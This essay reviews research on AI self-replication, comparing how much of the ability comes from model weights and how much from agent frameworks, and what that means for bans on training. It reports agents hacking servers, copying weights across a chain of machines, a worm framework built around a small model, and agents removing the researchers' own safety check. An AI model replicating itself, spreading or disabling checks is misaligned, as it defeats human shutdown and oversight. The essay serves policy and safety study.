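# AI Replication Ability Assembled After Training, and What It Means for Bans on Training

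## What a replicating AI system consists of and what a training ban covers

In AI safety, self-replication means that an AI system creates, without human help, a separate running copy of itself that can do what the original does. Researchers worry about it mainly because a system with copies is hard to shut off, since whoever stops one copy still has to find the others. Scientists and governments often list self-replication among the "red lines" that AI should not cross. A simple way to prohibit it by law is to ban developers from training a model to replicate.

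Training, however, produces only one part of an AI system that could replicate. The rest is ordinary software that someone, not necessarily the developer, adds later. Knowing what the parts are and who supplies them helps establish what a training ban covers.

Current models are capable enough for this to matter in practice. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports on tests at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In simplified settings, GLM-5.2 and stronger models could replicate from start to finish. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them.

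### Weights, training and inference

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, plus a fairly short program that uses them to predict text. Training sets these numbers. It starts with random values and adjusts them repeatedly until the model is good at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. Developers then usually train the model further by showing it examples of good answers or rewarding it for completing tasks.

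Training even a small language model is expensive. A common rule of thumb is that training takes 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) applied the rule to Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest language models available. It has 0.6 billion parameters and was trained on about 36 trillion tokens, so the estimate is on the order of 10²³ operations, far more than a hobbyist or a small research group can pay for.

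When training ends, the weights are stored in a file. Running the model to get outputs, which is called inference, doesn't change the weights, and anyone with the file and a suitable computer can do it. Some developers publish the file so that anyone can download, run and alter the model, which is then called an open-weight model. Others keep the file on their own servers and let customers send requests to the model, which is then called a hosted model. A provider can cut off a customer of a hosted model or switch the model off for everybody, but a developer can't do either once it has published the weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the best models, depending on the capability.

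### What people add after training

A bare model takes in text and puts out text. To make it act, people build scaffolding around it, which comes in three kinds.

The first is an agent framework, a program that calls the model in a loop. It sends the model a goal and a description of the current situation, carries out the action proposed in the reply, and sends back the result. The loop continues until the task is finished or time runs out. Tools are the actions the framework can take, such as running a command, opening a web page or editing a file. Persistent memory is a set of files that the agent writes and later reads, so that what it learned outlasts a single session or copy. Many papers use "harness" to mean much the same as "agent framework". *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, uses "harness" and "scaffold" interchangeably for all of an agent's fixed code, including the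 standing instructions placed before each request to the model.

The model and its scaffolding make up an assembled system, which replicates or fails to as a whole. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) at Fudan University in Shanghai list the parts of one such system, which they built as a single project folder. The folder held the weights, scripts that start the model as a service, a handful of source files (instructions, tools, the main loop and a memory module), a program that starts the agent, and a list of required software packages. The memory module kept only the running conversation and dropped the oldest parts when it grew too long, so the system had no persistent memory in the sense used here. The weights were the only part of the folder that required training to make.

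No one has to write these parts from scratch. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes the public agent framework OpenClaw and its derivatives as the fastest-growing open source projects in history. Many frameworks also work with more than one model. *InferenceBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI agents can speed up inference, used the public coding framework OpenCode and switched between models by changing one identifier. That identifier can specify either GLM-5, which is open-weight, or Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google hosts.

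### How a model comes to copy a file it cannot read

A language model on its own cannot copy itself, for two reasons. It cannot read the weights that determine its output, because they are not part of its input. It also produces only text, so even if it wrote perfect instructions for copying a file, something else would have to carry them out.

An agent framework removes both obstacles. As Hintze points out, the weights are a file on some disk, and an agent with access to that disk can copy the file and start a new instance from it. It does not need to know what is in the file. The result is exact, and the cost is that of copying a file, which is trivial next to the cost of training. (Hintze's own interest is in whether language models can evolve. Exact copies cannot, because nothing varies between parent and child.)

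### Two definitions of replication

Pan and colleagues set four conditions for replication. First, the system must do everything itself, including the planning. Second, the copy must be running and ready to take on tasks, so a backup on a disk does not count. Third, the copy must do whatever the original does, including replicate again, whereas earlier tests by OpenAI and Google DeepMind had asked agents to install a different, weaker model. Fourth, the copy must keep running if the original stops.

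Because of that last condition, the group worked with models it could run on its own machines. An agent that runs on a hosted model can copy its framework, tools and notes to a new machine, but the copy still sends its requests to the provider's server, so it stops working when the provider turns the server off. Under this definition, and with a general-purpose framework, 11 of the 32 systems the group tested replicated at least once.

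The other definition is older and broader. In 2023 the evaluation group ARC Evals, now called METR, introduced the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" (ARA). *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment et al., 2023) uses it for the ability to acquire resources, make copies and adapt to new challenges in the wild. The paper describes a hypothetical agent that earns money, buys computing power with it, installs its own weights and scaffolding on new machines, and changes approach when a strategy fails. The researchers tested agents on twelve tasks that each required some of these abilities, and the agents of the time completed only the easiest.

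People have since used the term more loosely. Zhou and Freeman describe it as a model "deploying and propagating itself without human control", with no mention of money. *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests from the UK's AI Security Institute, divides autonomous replication into obtaining resources, getting the weights out of the developer's control, replicating onto new computers, and persisting there for long periods. An earlier post by an ARC Evals researcher, *Autonomous replication and adaptation*, is more precise and tries to define a threshold. It is a personal attempt rather than an official standard, but it is specific enough to compare with the Fudan definition.

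| | Self-replication, in Pan and colleagues | ARA, in *Autonomous replication and adaptation* |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The system's own files, and credentials for a second machine | Its own weights and scaffolding code, internet access, a modest sum of money |
| Computing power | The experimenters provide it; the system has to log in | The system has to obtain it |
| Money | Not needed | It has to earn more than it spends |
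| Obstacles | Missing software and errors during installation | Also websites that close, changed bot checks, and some active opposition |
| What success produces | One more working copy | Copies with roughly the same starting resources, able to go on |

A system can easily meet the Fudan definition but not the ARA one if it can copy itself to a machine it has a password for but has no way to pay for another. A rule against "replication" would therefore apply much earlier under the Fudan definition. If the drafter doesn't define the word, whoever enforces the rule will have to choose between the definitions.

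### Capability, propensity and the developer's aim

Both definitions describe a capability, meaning what a system can do when someone sets it the task. Propensity is whether the system tries to replicate when nobody has asked it to. Kinniment and colleagues tested only capability, as did Pan and colleagues in their main experiment, where they told each system to replicate. Pan and colleagues add that harm does not depend on propensity, since a person with bad intentions can give the instruction.

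Propensity is also harder to establish, because asking the model is not enough. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) disputes the assumption that a bare model's answers to questions show how an agent built on it will behave. An agent receives different inputs, produces actions instead of prose, and interacts with its surroundings over many rounds, and its internal processing may differ too. The paper describes its evidence as preliminary and the question as open. For now, though, a model saying in a chat window that it would never copy itself is weak evidence about what an agent built on that model would do.

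Whether a ban on training for a certain purpose applies depends on what the developer was trying to achieve, not on the model's capability or propensity. A developer can aim for replication and fail, while one who never considered it can still produce a model that is able to replicate with the right software around it.

### A sample clause and a running case

The following clause is an invented illustration, not the text of any law:

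> No person may train an AI model with the objective that the model replicate itself or acquire resources.

A person breaks this rule only by training a model with one of the two forbidden aims. Hintze took Qwen3-0.6B and trained it further until it would output a short program that builds and trains a successor, which learns to output the same program in turn. That is training with the objective of replication, and the clause as written has no exception for research, so it would cover this work. This method of copying a model is slow and loses most of what the parent could do. A successor that learned from 2 billion tokens of its parent's output took about two days to make on a high-end data center chip, and on standard benchmarks it recovered only about a third of its parent's margin over random guessing. Copying the weight file is fast and loses nothing, but the clause doesn't cover it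 because it involves no training.

In a more ordinary case, a company legally trains a model to write and repair software and publishes the weights. Months later, a small web firm downloads them to a server. It installs a public agent framework, enters the model's name in the settings, and gives the agent a command line, a folder for notes and the password to a second server. An employee asks the agent to set itself up on the second server as well. The agent transfers its files, installs what is missing, and starts the model and then the framework. The copy runs, does what the original does, and would keep running if the first server failed, so all four of the Fudan conditions hold.

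No one seems to have broken the rule. The company trained a model, but its aim was good code. Users want the model to move files, install packages and start services, and replication needs the same skills. Pan and colleagues suggest that recent models can replicate partly because their training data contains so much public code and so many tutorials on building AI systems, which developers collect for other reasons. The web firm installed a program and changed a setting, but it did no training, and the model's weights are the same as when they were published. The framework's developers made a general-purpose tool and may never have heard of this model. The employee typed a request. The agent copied a file, which is not training, whether or not an agent could count as a "person".

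A regulator could try to make the clause cover the company by reading "objective" to include whatever a developer can foresee. But that reading would also cover nearly every other developer of a capable coding model, because they can all foresee that a model that is good at deploying software could deploy itself. Calling the installation of a framework "training" would not work either, because it doesn't change the model. The clause would apply if the web firm had fine-tuned the model on records of successful replications, since fine-tuning is training and the aim would be plain. It would then forbid the fine-tuned system but not the one that uses the framework, even though the two might behave in exactly the same way on the second server.

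In *Autonomous replication and adaptation*, the ARC Evals researcher suggested a different duty, under which developers would ensure that no model they train "could be used to build an LLM agent" that passes some fraction of a set of replication tasks. This duty depends on what other people could build with the model, regardless of the developer's purpose. It is also much more demanding, because the developer has to anticipate software that other people will write.

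The web firm now has a replicating system on its servers, and nobody has violated the sample clause. Either the clause is badly worded or training is the wrong stage to regulate, depending on how much of the ability to replicate was already in the weights the company published and how much the firm added by installing the framework.

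## Separating what the model can do from what the agent framework adds

The agent at the web firm needed both the company's weights and the public framework to copy itself. To see how much each contributed, we can start with a single turn of the agent loop.

### One cycle of the loop

*Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), the first study of the subject by Pan, Dai and colleagues, includes the log of a successful run. In that run, Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had the goal of starting a second copy of the system on the same machine.

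The framework sent the model this goal. The model replied with a short summary of the situation, a list of unknowns (such as whether the necessary files were there), a three-step plan, and one action, which was to list the contents of the project folder. The framework found the action in the text, ran it as a command and collected the output. It then sent the model a new message with the goal, the last action, the output, and a fixed reminder to keep to the format and never give up. The model's second reply recorded that the files were in place, cut the plan to two steps and proposed checking whether a network port was free. This took less than a minute. Some runs needed more than 30 such cycles.

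Training supplied the content of the model's replies, and the agent framework supplied everything else. The researchers gave no instructions on how to replicate, so the model had to use what it had learned and the files it found to work out which commands to use and what their output meant.

Persistence is harder to attribute to either the model or the framework. When Anthropic tested Claude 3 on related tasks in 2024, it attributed many of the failures to a lack of persistence. In the Fudan log, the framework repeats its reminder to keep trying. If an agent carries on after several failed commands, a reader can't tell from the log alone whether the cause is training or one line of text in the framework.

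### Thirty-two models in one framework

One way to separate the model's contribution from the framework's is to keep the framework fixed and change the model. Pan and colleagues did this in their 2025 study. They tested 32 models from nine developers, with sizes from under 2 billion to 123 billion parameters, and gave each model ten trials.

The original system ran in a container, an isolated environment that behaves much like a separate computer, and had to copy itself into a second one. The task description included the credentials for requesting the second container. The researchers deliberately left some necessary packages off the list of required software, so the system had to notice they were missing and install them. It had 40 minutes with a smaller model and two hours with a larger one. A trial succeeded if the model and the agent program were running in the second container and the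 agent answered a greeting from a tester.

The researchers also scored four milestones along the way:

- getting access to the second container
- transferring the code and the weights
- installing what the model needs and starting it
- starting the agent program so that it accepts tasks

Eleven of the 32 systems replicated at least once, although the paper gives the number as nine in some places. The success rate rose from 10% at 14 billion parameters to 70% at 123 billion. But size was only a rough guide to success. Qwen2.5-14B succeeded in 30% of its trials, and Qwen2.5-32B in 70%, the same as a Mistral model almost four times as large.

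The model's general ability mattered too. The group compared its results with scores on LiveBench, a public benchmark that covers coding, mathematics, reasoning, language, data analysis and following instructions. No system replicated unless its model averaged above about 39. The LiveBench average correlated with the success rate at 0.69, and of the six categories, language and coding scores correlated most strongly.

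The logs suggest why the weaker models failed. The researchers labelled every obstacle a system ran into, such as a missing program or a misused command, and recorded whether the system got past it. Llama3.3-70B overcame around 90% of its obstacles. Mistral-Nemo, which never replicated, is a tenth the size of Mistral-Large and overcame about half the share of obstacles that Mistral-Large did. The models all used the same framework, so these differences come from the models themselves.

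With only ten trials per model, a result of seven successes is compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 40% to 89%. A system with a true success rate of 10% would fail all ten trials about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), so some of the 21 systems that never replicated may be able to do it occasionally.

Pan and colleagues call their framework generic and say it has no special features for dangerous capabilities, but they changed the planning prompt, the part of its instructions that tells the model how to think through a task. They instructed the model to plan three steps ahead at each turn and to split each reply into five parts: an explanation of the current state, the remaining gaps, the findings so far, the plan, and the next action. According to the 2024 paper, making the model list its gaps gives it a reason to explore. Neither change is specific to replication, and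 both might help just as much with other tasks, such as repairing a website.

The Fudan University group's project page, *Breaking the Wall of AI Self-Replication*, describes the framework differently, as "optimized" to draw out the "innate potential" of the models. The two descriptions are compatible, because a general-purpose framework can still be tuned to get more out of a model. But neither paper reports trials without the changes, so it is unclear how much they helped.

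### Why OpenAI and Google DeepMind got different results

Developers who tested their own models had reached a much more reassuring conclusion. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024), the safety report for its o1 model, describes three main tasks related to autonomous replication: getting Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, running on a server; building a web service that gives access to a language model and checks requests through the Bitcoin network; and renting a machine with a graphics processor from a cloud provider. OpenAI's models passed none of them. They occasionally satisfied the automatic grader on the first two, but staff who read those runs found major parts missing. In several, the agent had used an easier model in place of Mistral 7B.

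OpenAI's *o3-mini system card* reports the same pattern for a later model. Google DeepMind had tested two versions of Gemini 1.0 on tasks such as installing Mistral 7B on a cloud machine, and neither could complete any of the tasks.

o1 and Gemini 1.0 ranked well above the Fudan group's models on many public leaderboards, so weaker models can't explain the earlier tests' results. Pan and colleagues attribute the difference to the agent frameworks, and argue that the earlier tests did not bring out all the models could do. OpenAI's own reports partly support this. For the server tasks, OpenAI used what it calls a "simple tool harness", and it kept the same one for o3-mini. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, o3-mini solved 61% of the tasks with OpenAI's internal tools but only 39% in a public framework called Agentless (the two runs used slightly different versions of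 the model). In another test o3-mini scored zero, and OpenAI suspects that one cause was the model's repeated attempts to use a tool that did not exist. OpenAI says its results are probably lower bounds, because better scaffolding could raise them substantially.

Still, this evidence is indirect, because OpenAI did not publish its harness in enough detail for others to rebuild it, and the Fudan group did not run o1 in its own framework.

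The tasks also differed, and this difference is better documented. OpenAI's agents had to set up an unfamiliar model from a written specification. The Fudan systems had to reproduce an installation that was already working, with the start-up scripts in the folder. Pan and colleagues consider their task more serious because the copy can replicate in turn. That is a good reason to worry more about success, but copying a working system along with its scripts is usually easier than setting one up from a specification. OpenAI's scoring also checked which model was running, and reviewers rejected runs in which the agent had swapped in another one. The Fudan test looked for a reply to a greeting, which doesn't reveal which model is answering, although the group also kept full logs.

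Easier access explains only part of the difference in results. The Fudan systems received their credentials in the task description, which is easier than opening an account with a cloud provider. But OpenAI's Mistral task also came with a machine, a graphics processor and a working network, and OpenAI's models still failed. Refusals may have played a small part. OpenAI notes that o1-preview, an earlier version of o1, often refused to do one of the subtasks, while neither model in the 2024 Fudan trials ever refused.

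The two sets of results are therefore compatible. The groups tested different models on different tasks in different frameworks, and no one can tell from the published data how much each difference mattered. For a regulator, this means that a model can fail the developer's replication tasks and still be able to replicate in the Fudan sense.

### A framework is necessary but not sufficient

With the same framework, 11 models replicated and the other 21 did not, so the framework alone is not enough for replication. Some framework is still necessary, because a model without one can only produce text.

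The 2024 trials show that a framework can't make up for a model's failure to work out what a task requires. In three of its ten runs, Llama3.1-70B never produced a workable plan. One problem was that the system didn't recognise that the copy needed a running model as well as a running agent program. Sometimes it started a dummy server and treated that as the model. This happened even though the correct start-up script was in the folder and the framework prompted the model at every step to identify what was still missing.

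The framework doesn't have to be elaborate, at least with a strong model. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, compares results on SWE-bench Verified for Claude Opus 4.5. The model solved 76.8% of the tasks in mini-SWE-agent, which is about 100 lines of code, and 77.6% in OpenHands, a far larger framework. A rule that tried to prevent replication by restricting frameworks would have to account for how quickly a competent programmer can write a usable one.

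The conclusion that a framework isn't sufficient holds only for general-purpose frameworks like the one at Fudan, because developers can also build competence into the framework itself. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), strong models wrote scaffolding to help a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini, on tests of reasoning about what other people think. The scaffolding improved its score in all 72 runs, and the best version raised it from about 0.49 to 0.91.

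In the extreme case, a framework could contain a complete copying script that starts on a single command. Almost any model could then start replication, including many of the 21 that failed at Fudan, but the ability would come from the script. A claim that a model "can replicate" therefore means little unless we know what the framework already contains.

### Revealed or created

The Fudan results could mean either that the ability to replicate was already in the weights and the framework revealed it, or that the framework helped create an ability that only the assembled system has.

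Research on post-training draws a similar distinction. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) defines elicitation as raising the probability of behaviour the model could already reach, and creation as widening the range of behaviour it can reach. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes a formal way to tell the two apart in fine-tuning. Neither paper covers agent frameworks, which don't change the model's weights, but the definitions apply to them fairly well.

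The phrase "innate potential" on the Fudan project page favours the first reading. The framework had no special features for replication, and success depended heavily on which model it used, which supports that reading. But no single reply from the model replicates anything, and the system gathers much of the information it needs during the run. In one successful run, Qwen2.5-72B started with a vague three-step plan. At the fifteenth step the plan still only mentioned using "the correct script", and the system needed two more rounds of searching to identify that script. The script's name could not have been in the weights, and reached the model through the loop.

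The dispute over whether an ability belongs to the model or to the agent framework is partly about what "capability" means. No experiment will settle that part, just as none will settle whether a pianist without a piano "can play." Harding and Sharadin (2024) treat the meaning of the term as a philosophical problem in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*

But the two readings predict different results, so researchers could test them by running every model in every framework on the same replication task, with many trials and a score for each milestone. The frameworks should include a bare loop with a single command-line tool, a general-purpose framework like Fudan's, and a framework with replication know-how written into it. If frameworks mostly reveal an ability the model already has, a model that succeeds in the richer frameworks should also succeed occasionally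 in the bare loop, and the same models should do best in every framework. If frameworks create the ability, some models will never succeed in the bare loop however often they try, and results will depend on the combination of model and framework.

Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, shows how to analyse such an experiment, using public results from coding benchmarks. Each run, meaning one model in one framework, gets an ability θ, which is the sum of three terms:

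θ = μ + γ + δ

Here μ is the model's contribution to a run's ability, γ is the framework's, and δ covers the effect of the particular pairing and random variation between runs. The log-odds that a run solves a task equal the run's ability minus the task's difficulty. Comparing how much μ, γ and δ vary across runs shows what share of the differences in ability comes from each.

Across all of SWE-bench Verified, the model accounted for 53% of the variation in scores, the framework for 38% and the particular pairing of the two for 9%. These figures are unreliable because 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one framework, which makes it hard to separate the model's effect from the framework's. Bulut therefore repeated the analysis on 35 runs in which ten models and ten frameworks overlapped. There the model's share was 81%, the framework's 14% and the pairing's 5%, though the model's share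 could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 93%. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, gave similar results. The pairing still mattered in individual cases. One company's agent gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet its best score, 53%, but gave GPT-4o one of its worst.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) comes closer to the ideal design, since it ran three open-weight models in three frameworks on the same 642 tasks. The model explained 2.7% of the variation in whether a run solved a task, and the framework 0.3%. Both figures are much smaller than Bulut's because they are shares of a total that also includes the large differences between easy and hard tasks. The model still explained about nine times as much of the variation as the framework. The framework did affect token use, with one model using twice as many tokens per solved task in one framework as in another.

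Other evidence, however, suggests that the framework can make a large difference. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a leaderboard on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in one framework and 34% in another, and GPT-5 fell from 46% to 12%. On a different benchmark, the six leading models scored within five percentage points of each other when they used the same framework.

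Much of the disagreement comes from which models people compare. Among top models, which are about equally good, changing the framework can easily matter more than changing the model. Across a range as wide as Fudan's, where the largest model has more than 70 times as many parameters as the smallest, the model matters far more. The framework also seems to matter less as models improve. In *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet range from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the framework, while those for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 all lie between 73.2% and 77.6%.

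Training can also make a model dependent on one framework. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites work by Thangarajah and colleagues in which models fine-tuned on records from one framework lost up to 29 points when moved to another. In such cases, part of the framework's apparent contribution comes from the weights.

All of these figures come from general agent benchmarks, mostly in coding. Replication may behave differently because it is a long chain of steps in which one unsolved problem can ruin the whole attempt. Suppose a task has 30 steps and the system can't recover from an error. If each step succeeds 97% of the time, the system finishes about 40% of its attempts. At 99% per step, it finishes about 74%. A framework that makes each step slightly more reliable could turn a system that usually fails to replicate into one that usually succeeds. That would look like a new ability to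 anyone who counted only complete successes, so the experiment should also score milestones.

The evidence so far suggests that the company in the running case supplied most of what made replication possible when it published a capable coding model. The web firm's contribution was necessary but ordinary. If so, the sample clause fails mainly because it depends on the developer's purpose. Much of the ability comes from training, even though nobody trained the model to replicate.

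### Granted access and ordinary malware

Critics of the Fudan studies point out that the researchers did much of the work in advance. The researchers told the system to replicate, gave it the credentials for the target, and left start-up scripts in its folder. An AI system that escaped from a developer's servers would not have this help.

Pan and colleagues reply that acquiring resources is a separate ability from replicating, and that agents often have access to other machines anyway. People let agents manage servers, and agents may come across passwords in files they read for another reason. Hintze argues more generally that no known organism replicates without help from its surroundings. Viruses depend on a host for practically all the machinery they use, yet people still say they replicate. Later experiments removed some of the help. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*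 (2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues report agents that broke into the target machine themselves.

The critics are right that the Fudan results don't show that a system could escape or support itself. But that matters less for the web firm, because an employee gave the agent a password to the second server as part of normal work. Anyone writing a rule to cover such systems has to assume that people will give them access.

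Another objection is that computer viruses and worms have copied themselves for decades without AI, so copying can hardly be a dangerous new threshold. A short script could copy a folder of weights to another machine and start the model there. The script would fail only one of Fudan's four conditions, which requires the AI system to do the planning itself.

The usual reply is that an agent can deal with problems its makers did not foresee. An ordinary script stops or does the wrong thing when a package is missing and nobody has written code for that case. The Fudan systems found and installed missing packages, and they took different routes to the goal in different trials. In further tests, Qwen2.5-72B also replicated onto machines with missing tools, occupied network ports or too little disk space.

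This reply works better for future systems than for the ones Fudan tested, which faced mostly installation problems and had nobody trying to stop them. A language model is also much larger than a typical virus. Hintze expects the covert spread of a current model to be easy to detect because of the storage and computing power it needs, though better hardware and algorithms could change that. Copying by itself is therefore a poor measure of danger. How much worse a replicating agent is than an ordinary worm depends on what the copies can do once running and how well they withstand attempts to remove them.

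## What tools and division of labour add

The Fudan systems received the password to the second machine, and a single agent did all the work. Two studies from 2026 required the agents to break into the target machine themselves. Palisade Research, a US lab that tests what AI systems can do, ran models in ordinary coding frameworks and split the job between two agents. A group led from the University of Toronto built an elaborate framework around one small model. Their results give some idea of what scaffolding adds beyond a basic loop and how much a better model can do without it.

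### Why Palisade used two agents

Air and colleagues at Palisade tested four open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen family. They ran the models unmodified in Codex CLI and Qwen Code CLI, two open-source frameworks that programmers use for everyday work. The target was a server with a graphics processor (GPU) and a web application that had one planted security flaw. The agent had to find the flaw, take full control of the server and get a copy of its own model running there. Nobody helped it after the first instruction.

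The researchers scored eight milestones. Four covered the break-in: finding the application, obtaining login details, logging in and gaining full control. The other four covered the copying: finding the model's files on the agent's own machine, transferring the weights, starting the model on the target and getting an answer from it. A run that reached the last milestone counted as a success.

The researchers used two agents because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. The framework sends the output of every command back to the model, so the text piles up quickly. By the time an agent has broken into a server, much of its context consists of web pages and failed attempts, which are no use for installing a model. The researchers therefore told the agent that broke in to start a second one and pass it the login details and a description of the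 copying job. The second agent ran on the same weights in the same framework, but its context was almost empty. This required only a few more lines of instructions and no new software.

The largest model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, accepted the task in 47 runs and refused it in the rest. It gained full control of the server in 64% of the 47 runs. The copying agent started in 32% and found the model files in 26%, and 19% ended with a working copy. Every run that transferred the weights produced a working copy.

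More runs failed at the handover than at any other step. In half of the runs with full control, the copying agent never started. Dividing the work saves context, but it also adds a step that can fail. Runs that failed after the handover usually did so because the context window filled up or the transfer took too long. Air and colleagues distinguish these problems from limits of capability. But running out of context still limits what the assembled system can do, and better scaffolding might remove that limit.

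A smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, did better. It gained full control in 28 of its 48 runs (58%), and in 27 of those its copying agent started and transferred the weights. Eleven of these runs then failed while starting the model on the target, which left a success rate of 33%. Qwen3.6-27B needed one GPU, while the largest model needed two. Since the two models ran in different frameworks, their results don't show whether the model or the framework made the handover more reliable. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a better comparison because it used the same framework and kind of GPU as Qwen3.6-27B. Its copying agent started in only 10 of the 25 runs in which it had full control, so the models probably account for at least part of the difference.

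How much the division of labour helped is unknown. Every Qwen run used two agents, so there is no single-agent result to compare with.

### Copies that make further copies

The Fudan definition requires that a copy be able to replicate in turn, and answering a question does not show that it can. Air and colleagues tested this separately by starting each new attack from a machine that an agent had set up. The largest Qwen model succeeded in 19% of runs against the first target, 9% against the second and 6% against the third.

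The rate fell even though the share of runs that gained full control rose from 64% to 94% and then to 96%. The later runs failed more often at the copying stage. Each target also had a different flaw and set-up, so the falling rate is not clear evidence that each generation was worse than the one before.

In a further experiment, the researchers rented one machine each in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on the Canadian machine. The model broke into the American machine and started a copy of itself there. That copy did the same to the Finnish machine, and the Finnish copy did the same to the Indian one. The three hops took 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers then stopped the experiment, with the last copy still working.

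This run shows that an unattended chain is possible, but not how often one would succeed. If every hop succeeded a third of the time, as in the model's single-hop tests, a chain of three hops would succeed about once in 27 tries.

### Three generations of Claude with one tool

Palisade also tested hosted models from three generations of Anthropic's Claude Opus and three of OpenAI's GPT-5. Min (2026), in *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines*, explains that these models could not copy themselves because their model files are not publicly available. The researchers had them install Qwen instead.

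Here a single agent did the whole job, in a minimal framework with one tool for running commands. The framework stayed the same for all three generations of Claude Opus, but the results changed a great deal:

| Runs that reached each stage | Opus 4 (May 2025) | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the task | 36 | 37 | 36 |
| Gained full control | 36 | 37 | 35 |
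| Transferred the weights | 8 | 32 | 35 |
| Started the model | 4 | 26 | 34 |
| Got an answer from the copy | 2 (6%) | 6 (16%) | 29 (81%) |

All three models broke in almost every time. Opus 4 usually failed to transfer the weights. Opus 4.5 usually transferred them and started the model, but rarely got it to answer. Opus 4.6 usually completed the whole job. Chance can't explain the gap between Opus 4 and Opus 4.6, whose success rates have 95% confidence intervals of roughly 2% to 18% and 65% to 90%.

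The rise from 6% to 81% therefore came from the models. This is the strongest evidence in either study against the idea that replication depends mainly on clever scaffolding. OpenAI's models show a similar jump, from no successes for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 to 33% for GPT-5.4. The Qwen models also improved. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B gained full control in 36% of its runs, and its successor, with the same size and framework, did so in 81%.

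The 81% figure measures how well Opus 4.6 breaks into a server and installs another company's model, Qwen. Opus did not replicate itself, because the copy ran on Qwen and could do only what Qwen can do. This makes the experiment closer to OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's earlier tests than to Fudan's.

This arrangement also does not fit the sample clause, which forbids training a model with the objective that "the model replicate itself". Claude did the work but made no copy of itself, while the Qwen weights it copied were just files on a disk. Even if a developer had trained a model specifically to spread a different model, the part of the clause about replication would not apply. To cover such a case, a rule has to refer to copying an AI system, whichever model does the copying.

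### A large framework for a small model

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (June 2026), the Toronto group of Guan, Blanchard and colleagues described a computer worm (a program that spreads by copying itself between machines) that used a language model to choose its methods. The model was an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one data center GPU.

Models of this size have well-known weaknesses as agents. They attempt steps in the wrong order, repeat approaches that have already failed, forget passwords they found earlier and write faulty code. The researchers suspected that such models reason well enough for the task but mostly lack information, since their weights hold less knowledge than those of larger models. They designed the framework to supply the missing information.

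The framework divides the job into eight phases, from surveying the network to starting a copy. Ordinary code checks that the agent has achieved the aim of one phase before it can begin the next, so the model's errors about how much access it has don't carry forward. Each phase also has a limited number of steps. If the agent makes no progress, the framework makes it try another approach or move to another machine.

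Each step within a phase involves several requests to the model. One produces a plan and another checks it against earlier attempts. Others choose a tool, extract the useful facts from its output and judge whether the agent is making progress. The same model answers them all, but each request has a single purpose and includes only the relevant information. The Toronto framework therefore divides the work within each agent as well as between agents, while Palisade divided it between two agents.

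The framework also includes tools for routine jobs that small models get wrong, such as transferring files between different kinds of machine. Other code turns common error messages into short hints. A library supplies guidance for the current situation, and a memory stores findings that would otherwise drop out of the context window. The copies share what they learn and avoid machines that another copy is attacking or has already taken over.

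The worm also divides work between machines. Those with a GPU can run the model, while those without one run only the framework and send their requests to a machine that has the model. This lets the worm use printers and cameras that could never run a language model, whereas Palisade's agents could copy themselves only to servers with suitable GPUs.

### What the Toronto worm achieved

Guan and colleagues released the worm 15 times in an isolated network of 33 simulated machines, each with at least one planted flaw, and let it run for seven days. On average it gained full control of 23.1 machines and started copies on 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. Some runs reached seven generations. (The paper also says that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%. The higher figure seems to be a share of the 31.3 flaws that the worm identified.)

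Individual attempts were much less reliable than these totals suggest. Of 954 attempts to take over a machine, 306 (32%) produced a copy. The agent found the right flaw in 82% of attempts but gained full control in only 44% of those. In about two thirds of the failures at that stage, it chose a suitable technique but carried it out incorrectly, often by writing faulty code. The framework could organise the model's work but couldn't make the model write correct code. The worm still spread because other copies kept trying the machines that earlier copies had failed to take.

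Once the agent had full control, it started a copy 88% of the time. Much of this success came from tools the researchers wrote for packaging the worm, installing what it needed and starting it. They wrote these because the model kept making errors when it tried to install the software by itself. The framework contained much of the knowledge about copying that the Fudan systems had to work out as they went along.

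The model still had to deal with problems that the tools did not cover. On some operating systems, for example, new copies stopped at once because of a fault in one of the researchers' own safety checks. Several times the agent that had made the copy read the error message, found the check in the code and removed it. (The controls that kept the worm inside the test network ran outside the simulated machines, where the agent could not reach them.)

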